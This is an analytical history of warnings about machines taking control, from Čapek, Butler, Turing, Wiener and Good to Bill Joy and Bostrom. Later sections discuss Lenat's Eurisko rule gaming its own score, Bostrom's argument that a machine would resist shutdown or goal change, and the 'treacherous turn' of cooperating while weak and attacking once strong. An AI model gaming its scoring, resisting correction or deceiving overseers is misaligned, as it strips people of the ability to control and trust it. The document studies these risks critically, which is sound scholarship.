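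Six months before *R.U.R.* appeared, Čapek reviewed a book about work and summarised its claim that machines are "slaves of iron" that have made human slaves unnecessary. But he didn't expect machines to revolt. In June 1935 he read about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, and protested in a newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He rejected "with outright horror" the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He explained that his own robots were organic and that he had been thinking of chemistry when he invented them.

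So Čapek feared mass production rather than machines. He thought a revolt of the machines was impossible, even though people associate the idea with him. But his denial is not good evidence that machines are safe, because it came from reverence for life, not from any study of what machines could do.

Audiences found other meanings in the play. The Spectator (1923) reported on a debate about it at St Martin's Theatre in London, where the writer G. K. Chesterton thought it was about capitalism and Commander Kenworthy, a member of Parliament, thought it was about the madness of war. Horáková finds that Europeans tended to see the robot as a representation of people becoming mechanical, whereas Americans saw a descendant of Frankenstein's monster. Heywood Broun (1922), in *In the New York Theaters*, called the play "an intellectual melodrama" and joked that it used sociological discussion to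 give the audience a rest from the thrills. The American understanding prevailed, although a Paris production of 1924 was the first to put a tin robot on the stage. Čapek acknowledged at the end of his column that he had been defeated, and said this was the only honour he claimed.

### The other warnings of the decade

Several well-known people warned of the end of humanity in the 1920s. Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about human extinction, treats their warnings as a single "extinction panic" in his New York Times essay *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024). He uses the term for a short, intense period of pessimism about the survival of the species. He argues that such panics follow rapid changes in science, technology and geopolitics, and die down as people get used to the changes. The panic of the 1920s followed a world war, a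 pandemic and a run of startling inventions.

His best-known example is Winston Churchill, then a former minister trying to get back into Parliament. Churchill (1924) wrote in *Shall we all commit suicide?*, an article for Nash's Pall Mall Magazine, that mankind now had the tools for "its own extermination" and had not become noticeably more virtuous or better led. He wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a town in a single blast, with the force of a thousand tons of the explosive cordite. He also discussed pilotless aircraft and chemical and biological weapons.

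The socialist H. G. Wells expected much the same. He predicted that humanity's failure to learn from the war would lead to new wars, and eventually to extinction or "a degradation beyond our present understanding". He thought the next war would make the largest bombs of 1918 "seem like little crackers". The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had experienced bombing himself, wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation. He did not say there that anyone was about to manage it. The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, whose work Čapek had studied during the war, remarked in 1924 that the best prophets of the day feared people would use their knowledge "to commit suicide".

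R. Austin Freeman, a popular author of detective novels, argued in *Social Decay and Regeneration* (1921) that reliance on new technology was degrading the human species and might even destroy it. A similar decline occurs in the first half of *R.U.R.*, where people grow so idle that, as Alquist complains, they won't lift a hand to feed themselves.

Churchill's conduct suggests that he did not consider extinction certain. Harper thinks such a period is a panic because people are convinced that humanity is beyond redemption and bound to destroy itself, and he finds this fatalism in Churchill. But Churchill ended the article by stressing the importance of the League of Nations, which governments had set up after the war to keep the peace, and he would have had little reason to recommend a remedy if he thought none could work. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), League officials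 reprinted the article as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed more than 250,000 copies within two weeks. Churchill was delighted and wrote several more articles in support of the League.

Harper also says that the fear of extinction "gripped" the general public, but his evidence is mostly quotations from prominent men. The pamphlet's circulation and the success of *R.U.R.* show that such ideas had a large audience, but not that the audience was more afraid than people had been in 1900 or would be in 1935. Paul Rock's complaint about unproven background anxieties applies here too. Harper adds that nearly every generation has thought it would be the last, which makes his case harder to prove, because he has to show that people in the 1920s were more fearful than usual.

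But he says the resemblance between the two decades does not make today's fears baseless. Some past panics grew out of bad science, he says, while others, such as those of the Cold War, concerned real threats.

The evidence behind the warnings of the 1920s varied just as much. Churchill, Wells and Haldane could point to four years of industrial warfare, gas and air raids, and physicists' discovery that atoms hold enormous energy. Freeman could point to factories, but they had not driven any people extinct. The fear that artificial people would revolt was based only on a play, "R.U.R."

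### Nishimura's artificial man

*R.U.R.* convinced at least one scientist that the human species might be "destroyed by the pinnacle of its creation", according to Harper. Makoto Nishimura, a biology professor in Japan when the play came to Tokyo, decided to prevent that destruction by making benevolent artificial people. Harper dates the play's arrival in Tokyo to 1923, but Horáková and the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Robot the Most Famous Czech Celebrates 100 Years*, both date it to 1924.

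In 1928 Nishimura showed the result, a large seated figure that he named Gakutensoku, roughly "learning from the laws of nature". Compressed air moved its head and hands and changed its facial expression, and it could hold a pen and write. Like the mechanical servants of ancient Alexandria, it had no intelligence.

Unlike the storytellers, Nishimura believed in the danger and spent years working on a remedy. He assumed that a created mind would take on the character its maker intended. Helena makes a similar assumption in the play when she gives Radius a library and expects him to become humanity's equal. He decides to become its master instead. Gakutensoku couldn't show whether the assumption was right, because it had no mind and so could be neither benevolent nor hostile.

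### Asimov and the Frankenstein complex

The American writer Isaac Asimov grew tired of stories about robots that attack their makers. He called the assumption that robots would turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex" and thought *R.U.R.* had strengthened it. In Horáková's summary of his view, the older stories were about a private quarrel between a master and his artificial servant, and Čapek enlarged it into a war between humanity and its robots. American magazines then published many stories with that plot.

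Asimov answered that a robot is a tool, a machine combined with a computer, and that engineers build safeguards into tools. A knife has a hilt so the user's hand doesn't slip onto the blade. In "Runaround" (1942) he set out his Three Laws of Robotics, which the manufacturer builds into every robot. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

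Asimov's argument has some force, since manufacturers do want their products to be safe and a machine need not resent its owner. People who expect machines to rebel just because Frankenstein's creature did are making the mistake that Asimov named. But his reply depends on engineers knowing how to build the laws into a robot, and in fiction he could simply write that they did.

Even in Asimov's fiction, the laws cause trouble. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium they need to stay alive. A danger near the selenium pool could destroy him. The men gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls him forward only weakly, while his designers have strengthened the Third Law because he was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool the two laws balance, and Speedy circles it while the men run out of time. One of them finally walks out into the deadly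 heat so that the First Law will override the others and make Speedy rescue him.

Asimov's story keeps the problem of control without a rebellion. Speedy feels no resentment, and his makers have not offended any god. They wrote sensible rules but failed to foresee how the rules would combine. Elijah's safeguard on his golem also worked as designed until circumstances changed.

### How the fears turned out

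The revolt of manufactured workers did not come. Harper observes that machines did not replace human life and labour, although some people in the 1920s had predicted they would. The machines of that decade gave no reason to fear an uprising, since a figure worked by compressed air could not plan one. Nobody could have known then whether the fear was groundless for all machines or only premature. Čapek can't be blamed for a false alarm, because he made no such forecast and later rejected the idea.

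Freeman's fear is harder to judge. Humanity depends on technology far more than it did in 1921 and has not died out, so he was wrong about annihilation if he expected it soon. Whether he was right about degradation depends on what counts as a degraded life, and people disagree about that.

The warnings about weapons were largely sound. The atomic bomb came 21 years after Churchill's article. It weighed more than four tonnes, far more than the orange-sized bomb he had imagined, but it had roughly fifteen times the force. Wells was right that the next war would make the bombs of 1918 look small. Neither war nor weapons have caused the extinction that both men thought possible. Harper concludes that people don't appear to be very good at foretelling doom. His conclusion fits the predictions about robots much better than those about weapons, as he acknowledges when he writes that we live in the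 world many people in the 1920s saw coming.

Churchill wrote of chemical warfare that "only the first chapter has been written of a terrible book". Less than a year later, governments signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Harper notes that armies did not use chemical weapons on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, and takes this as proof that action is possible.

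Besides the Protocol, fear of retaliation contributed to that restraint, since both sides had stocks of gas. The ban held less well where the victims could not retaliate. Italy had joined the Protocol but still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. There is also no sign that Churchill's article itself influenced the diplomats. Still, the warning about gas was not a false alarm like the robot revolt, because governments had acted on the danger. They also had far better evidence than Nishimura did, because gas had already killed or injured about a million people.

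## From story to argument: Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

The argument that machines might come to rule their makers was already more than fifty years old when Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties who ran a sheep station and had been reading Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier. Butler applied Darwin's theory to levers, clocks and steam engines, and concluded that people were breeding their own successors.

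Readers of the golem legends have to accept that a clay man can grow. Butler gave reasons for his conclusion, and readers can check them one at a time.

### Butler's evolving machines

Butler started from how fast machines improve. He contrasted the progress from the lever, the simplest machine, to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, with the much slower change in animals and plants. If machines kept improving this quickly, he reasoned, they would eventually acquire a power of self-regulation that would serve them as intellect serves humans, and humans would become the inferior race.

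Butler answered the objection that machines cannot breed by arguing that people do it for them, when they build machines and replace old models with better ones. He expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), called "The Book of the Machines", and added a comparison with red clover. Clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, but nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system.

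He then argued that people would be unable to change their minds, because more of them spent their lives tending machines every year and everyone was coming to rely on what the machines provided. In the letter he calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and says that readers who think this impossible prove that their servitude has already begun. In *Erewhon* he estimates that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their tools, including knives and clothes, and all knowledge of mechanics.

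In Butler's account, machines can take control without a rebellion. People who use machines profitably do better than people who don't, so everyone adopts them. Butler wrote that the machines "serve that they may rule". Čapek's shareholders and governments later lost control in much the same way. Butler thought people would live under the machines as horses and dogs live under people, and would probably be better off, so he did not expect a massacre. Such subjection would still be an existential threat if it were permanent.

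Butler's argument is weakest where it moves from dependence to rule, since people would starve without wheat but are not governed by it. He therefore needs machines to develop minds, and he argues only that nobody can rule this out. Machines have little consciousness now, he says, but molluscs don't have much either, and other animals went on to develop more. He also ignores the fact that breeders keep the animals that suit them, which he must have known as a sheep farmer. If people choose which machines survive, we might expect the machines to become tamer.

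*Erewhon* is a satire, and it is hard to say how far Butler meant any of it. Its narrator visits a country whose people once destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reached by compromise. A professor of hypothetics had convinced them that machines would supplant humanity. A rival philosopher in the novel argues that machines are only extra limbs. Butler had taken that side himself in an 1865 article, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), later reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

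Some reviewers thought Butler was mocking Darwin. John Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, writes that Darwin was offended, although Butler stayed with Darwin in the year *Erewhon* came out. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied any wish to laugh at Darwin. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that they were aimed at another book, which he would not name. Since he called his own argument specious, he was not issuing a warning and should not be counted as a failed prophet. But his reasons for writing do not determine whether the steps of the argument are sound, and later readers took those steps seriously.

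### Turing's machines that learn

One of those readers was Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the principles of the general-purpose computer in 1936. He spoke on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, whose regular panel included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Max Newman. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) questioned the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. He proposed a machine that would remember its experiences and learn from a teacher, who would reward and correct it with signals standing for pleasure and pain.

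A machine that learns can improve within its own lifetime, so Turing's argument did not need the ages of evolution that Butler's did. Turing thought that once such machines existed, it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

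Turing ended the lecture there, leaving a large gap in the argument behind his "therefore". A machine could be far cleverer than its owners and still do what they asked. In another radio talk that year, he considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that people would feel greatly humbled even if this worked. He also said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He does not seem to have been very frightened. He predicted that the strongest opposition to intelligent machines would come from intellectuals worried about their jobs, but thought they would be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

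### Wiener and the monkey's paw

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had seen machines learn. In December 1959 he lectured on the consequences of cybernetics to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed Butler's prediction.

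Wiener's evidence came from a program that played checkers, or draughts, on an IBM computer. A simple program of this kind gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games to work out which weights would have fitted best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, the program could beat the man who had written it, although it remained clumsy at finishing off an opponent. He concluded that such machines escape from the completely effective control of their makers. That overstates the case, since the programmer can no longer predict the program's moves but can still switch off the computer.

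To explain why this might matter, Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", a ghost story by W. W. Jacobs. A man acquires a talisman that grants three wishes and asks for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, hears a ghost knock at the door, and uses his last wish to send it away. In Jacobs's original, a holy man has put a spell on the paw to teach people not to interfere with fate, so the story is about Nemesis. Wiener left the holy man out because he wanted only the way the paw grants wishes literally, giving the father exactly what he asked for and nothing else he cares about.

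Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice, a story that goes back to Lucian's tale of an enchanted pestle, to make a separate point about time. The boy sets a broom to carry water and is close to drowning when his master returns. Wiener observed that the boy might have drowned before finding the counter-spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's library. The operator of a machine needs a way to stop it and must also learn in time that something has gone wrong. A machine that works much faster than people can follow may finish before they understand what it is doing. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his legs are.

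Wiener's warning combines the two tales. When people start a machine that they cannot interrupt in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a computer that runs a bottle factory for maximum output and bankrupts the owner by making bottles nobody will buy. The example illustrates a badly chosen purpose well, but it illustrates the danger of speed less well, because a sensible owner would notice the unsold bottles long before they ruined him.

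His military example has both elements. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival, and in such a war nobody would have months to notice the mistake.

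Wiener also made a much weaker argument, based on slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but these qualities are not fully compatible, and clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their duller Roman masters. He inferred that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines become more capable. But Greek slaves already had wishes of their own when Romans bought them, and Wiener gave no reason to think a machine would acquire wishes merely by becoming more intelligent.

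Wiener returned to these themes in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book in which he called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. He wrote that the future would be an ever more demanding struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not "a comfortable hammock" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019). When U.S. News & World Report asked him in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that the danger was real and was essentially one of intellectual laziness.

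Wiener could sound like a preacher. In 1949 he drafted an essay for the New York Times, which never ran it. The essay ended by saying that we could be humble and live well with the machines, or be "arrogant and die". His examples don't depend on pride at all, though out of context the line seems to promise punishment for it. A practical kind of humility would help the factory owner, because it would make him doubt that he has described what he wants correctly and check before he starts the machine.

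### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, disagreed with Wiener about what it showed. In September 1960 he published a refutation in *Science*. In its central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. To believe otherwise, he argued, a person must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion too.

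Samuel was surely right about the machines of 1960. His reply also answers the argument from slavery, because a slave without wishes has no reason to manage his master. It is much weaker against Wiener's main argument. The monkey's paw shows no sign of wanting the son dead, and the bottle factory has no wish to harm its owner. Both do what someone told them to do. If a machine does only what people tell it to do, it will also carry out a badly chosen purpose, faithfully and perhaps very fast.

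Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes how this could happen. His program derived its weights by rules he had written, so in a sense he had put the weights in, but he had not chosen them and did not know beforehand what they would be. The mathematician I. J. Good gave a similar example in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the cliché that computers do only what programmers tell them had "begun to wear thin", since some machine proofs were better than any the programmers would have thought of. One of these proofs shows that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. The Greek mathematician Pappus had found that proof in antiquity, but the programmers had not supplied it.

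In 1983 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described a small real case. His program Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored each one by the value of the discoveries it helped to produce. One new rule quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat's group found that whenever another rule discovered something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rule had no will, and every step followed from Lenat's code. It satisfied the scoring system without doing any of the work the score was supposed to measure, which is very much what Wiener had described. It did no harm, because Lenat had time to notice and correct it.

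Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begins by calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In later comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and complained that people who shared it were blaming computers for human failings. But he also noted that Wiener had been calm about machines in 1952, when Wiener expected them to remain far simpler than the brain and thought their only dangers were those of human stupidity in material form. Samuel considered that judgment still valid in 1981. Wiener's later argument hardly contradicts it, since a foolish wish is a form of human stupidity. The difference by 1960 was in how quickly a machine might carry out such a wish.

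### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, and the two had talked there about intelligent machines. His best-known paper contains the argument that later writers on superintelligence built upon. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
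2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

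The first three steps are nearly true by definition. They don't show that anyone can build such a machine, and Good didn't claim they did. He spent most of the paper on how networks of artificial neurons might learn language and meaning. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had argued on television that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that anyone able to build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the money.

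More depends on the fourth step. The first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who designed it, so it should be able to improve on itself at least once. Whether an explosion follows depends on the size of each later improvement. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, a hundred generations multiply the original ability by nearly 14,000. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's definition does not determine which of these would happen. In 1962 he had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it.

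Good's final condition has attracted less attention than the rest. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people usually leave it out when they quote the passage, and organism.earth, a website that collects quotations, omits it too. Without the condition, the conclusion is reckless. Even with it, the conclusion has a problem, because Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, and they would need some control over it before they could trust its advice.

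Docility might not be enough either. Elijah of Chelm's golem was docile when it bent down to take off his boots, and a docile machine could still carry out Wiener's bottle order exactly as given. Good seems to have partly understood this. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he had said that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that what mattered was giving the machines the aim of serving people. He did not explain how to do that.

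Even so, Good was mostly hopeful in the 1960s. He opened the 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A colleague had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good proposed that such a machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative. In 1962 he had imagined American and Russian machines meeting at a summit conference and deciding to merge, which he considered a possible route to world government.

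In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Like Turing, he assumed without argument that the machine would have purposes of its own, as humans do.

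### Why the alarm faded

Wiener's warnings made headlines, including "Machines That Think Held Evil". By October 1964 the subject was familiar enough that Gilbert Burck (1964) opened his Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, by claiming that the notion of man-made devices destroying man had haunted the human race since its beginnings. He mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. The idea that fear of computers only repeats an old story is therefore about as old as popular fear of computers.

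Wiener had died that March, and the machines soon began to disappoint their funders. In 1962 Good had expected that people would be able to program computers in ordinary language only when machines could translate almost perfectly. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and funding for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of artificial intelligence research had produced the major impact its supporters had promised, and Britain cut much of its funding too. Samuel added a reason drawn from factory work. He recalled that in the early 1950s Wiener and most others had failed to see how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world, where even menial jobs depend on eyesight.

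Few people keep fearing machines that fail at simple tasks, such as translating a newspaper or picking up a bolt. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the existential safety of AI, most thought about the problem remained extremely speculative until the turn of the millennium. Expert alarm rose when a machine learned to beat its programmer and subsided when progress slowed, which is hard to square with the view that the fear owes nothing to the technology. The timing is only suggestive, however, because newspapers lose interest in most subjects after a few years.

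Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* treats the episode as a false alarm and remarks that Wiener's prophecies, like Butler's, did not come true. This is too quick, because Butler disowned his prophecy and most of Wiener's warnings were about what to expect if machines were built in a certain way. A conditional warning is not refuted when its condition has not yet been met, and Wiener gave no date for these. He even declined to endorse his friends' forecast that a machine would play master chess within 10 to 25 years, though he did make bolder predictions of unemployment from automatic factories.

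Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. On Seneca's scale this forecast came too early, but that doesn't settle whether it was groundless, because some of the claims behind it had much better evidence than others. The weakest evidence was for Good's claim that machines could become so capable, which he based mainly on a checkers player, a few geometry proofs and a count of the neurons in the brain. Wiener had good evidence that a machine can fail its makers by doing what they asked, since anyone who has written a program has seen this happen on a small scale. Whether people could correct such a machine in time depended on what they let it run, which in 1960 was mostly up to them.

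Good later came to doubt that people would stay in control of such machines. In 1998, when he was over eighty, he wrote a short account of his life, in the third person, to accompany an award. Barrat found it among his papers. In it, Good quoted his old sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought countries would race one another to build the machines, so nobody would be able to stop them from taking over.

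## Bill Joy in 2000 and the superintelligence debate of 2014 to 2016

In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered sentient robots science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) warned that technologies his own industry was helping to create might drive humanity to extinction.

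### Machines that copy themselves

Kurzweil had given Joy part of a forthcoming book, and the passage that troubled him most describes machines taking control without a revolt. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Butler had argued much the same in *Erewhon*. The reader learns only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, wrote the passage. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing friends the passage and watching their reaction when they learned who had written it.

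Joy's own argument begins with copying. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He saw this danger in three fields:

- **Genetic engineering:** someone might make a contagious plague, by accident or on purpose.
- **Nanotechnology**, or engineering on the scale of molecules: it might produce "assemblers", tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule. If these copied themselves without limit, they could destroy all life, a disaster known as "gray goo".
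- **Robotics:** Joy thought it only a small step from one intelligent robot to a species of them.

Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, putting mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals.

Joy thought computing power might make intelligent robots possible by 2030, and that a breakthrough in molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. After decades of trying to make software reliable, he also doubted that engineers could make these machines work as intended, because "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". This observation from his own work is better evidence than anything he wrote about Faustian bargains and Pandora's boxes.

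Joy concluded that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies, even if that meant giving up some kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. His model was biological weapons, which the United States gave up on its own before an international treaty banned them in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the treaty has never had inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its weapons programme after signing. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. Joy did acknowledge that checking compliance would be even harder for technologies that companies develop for profit.

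People who knew about the dangers Joy described told him that these were nothing new and that experts had already written about them. He replied that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it. The worry was old, but this did not show whether anyone had dealt with the danger.

A quarter of a century later, nobody has built an assembler, so Joy's fear of them was at best too early. Nobody has built a robot that copies itself from raw materials either, though 2030 has yet to come. Joy had much better grounds for worrying about biology, because viruses already copy themselves. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook, New York, made live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA they had ordered by post. They needed a laboratory and expert training, so knowledge alone was not quite enough, and no engineered plague has followed. Joy worried surprisingly little about his own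 field, computing. He thought a self-copying program could at worst disable a machine or a network, but in 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran.

### The society Joy left out

The same month, John Seely Brown, director of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher from Berkeley, replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that Joy had left out the people who would regulate new technologies, resist them or refuse to buy them. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Both groups had looked only at the technology. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island later slowed the nuclear industry to a crawl. Genetic engineering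 seemed to be going the same way, since consumers were boycotting modified food and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds.

Brown and Duguid also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", or assuming that the steps after the first are trivial. The charge fits Joy well. In one experiment, a short chain of amino acids copied itself, and he took this as a hint that replication in general might be impossible to control.

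Brown and Duguid's most interesting idea is the self-unfulfilling prophecy, a warning that helps prevent what it predicts. They believed that Thomas Malthus gave such a warning when he predicted that population would outrun food, and H. G. Wells when he predicted that technology would crush society, but they offered no evidence. Rising harvests probably did more to prevent famine than Malthus's warning did, and Wells's warnings in the 1920s did not stop the Second World War. The nuclear example is also one-sided, because the forces that slowed power stations did not keep the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads. Society may find it easier to stop a product that customers can refuse than a weapon that governments want.

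If Brown and Duguid are right, though, alarms help keep society safe, and someone has to raise them. They seem to have recognized this, since they ended by saying people should be grateful to Joy.

Brown and Duguid were also right in 2000 that computer science was nowhere near a machine with the learning, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. For language, this held for about twenty years, until programs trained on enormous quantities of text, called large language models, began to converse fluently. They had thought that the lack of a social life handicapped robots most, because people learn to speak and think from one another. Large language models also lack a social life, but they learned from written records of human social life.

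### Bostrom's reason for expecting trouble

Joy said little about why an intelligent robot would harm anyone. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to outcompete humans for energy and space, much as northern mammals displaced most of South America's marsupials once the continents joined. Turing and Vinge had assumed that a superior machine would act independently of humans. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to explain in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) why such a machine would do harm. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already defended the book's two central claims.

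Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips or to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with human values. He argues that a machine could be extremely good at getting paperclips even if it lacked the wisdom to see that they don't matter.

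His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine will make more paperclips next year if it still exists and still wants to make them. It therefore has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, even if it places no value on its own life. More energy and raw material would help it too.

In the book, Bostrom combined these claims with Good's intelligence explosion. He argued, as Simeone (2022) recounts in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, that the first superintelligence might gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and that humanity could die out simply because the machine's construction projects destroyed people's habitat. Such a machine might cooperate while it was weak and attack once it was strong, which Bostrom calls "the treacherous turn".

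This argument is better than Wiener's comparison with clever slaves because it assumes only that the machine pursues the goal its makers gave it and whatever serves that goal. But the orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, so it cannot show how likely a dangerous one is. The convergence thesis describes reasons for a machine to act in certain ways, and other reasons can outweigh them. Some of these reasons can also be weak. For example, a machine whose task ends in a minute gains little by surviving until next year.

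Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted a related objection from Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. He said the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". The distinction is sound, but it is reassuring only as long as people don't build machines that have both, and companies now compete to sell software that carries out long tasks on its own.

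Bostrom's treacherous turn is hard to test for. If safe and dangerous machines both behave well while they are weak, researchers cannot use good behaviour to tell them apart, and no amount of it could prove Bostrom wrong. They would have to examine how a machine reaches its decisions, or catch a less skilful one attempting the turn too soon.

### The demon and the Luddite Award

Famous people soon took up the warning. Luciano Floridi (2022) collected their best-known statements in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. In October 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and compared its makers to the man in stories who summons a demon and trusts his pentagram and holy water to control it. In December Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the following month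 Bill Gates wrote that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

Marginal Revolution pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher. Their fame was not evidence that AI was dangerous, and neither was Musk's image of a demon, which belongs to the same tradition as the sorcerer's apprentice. Two others who were worried made a more careful case in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted safety research to start early because it would probably take decades. They feared extinction as a side effect of what a machine did, not as the aim of one that had "woken up".

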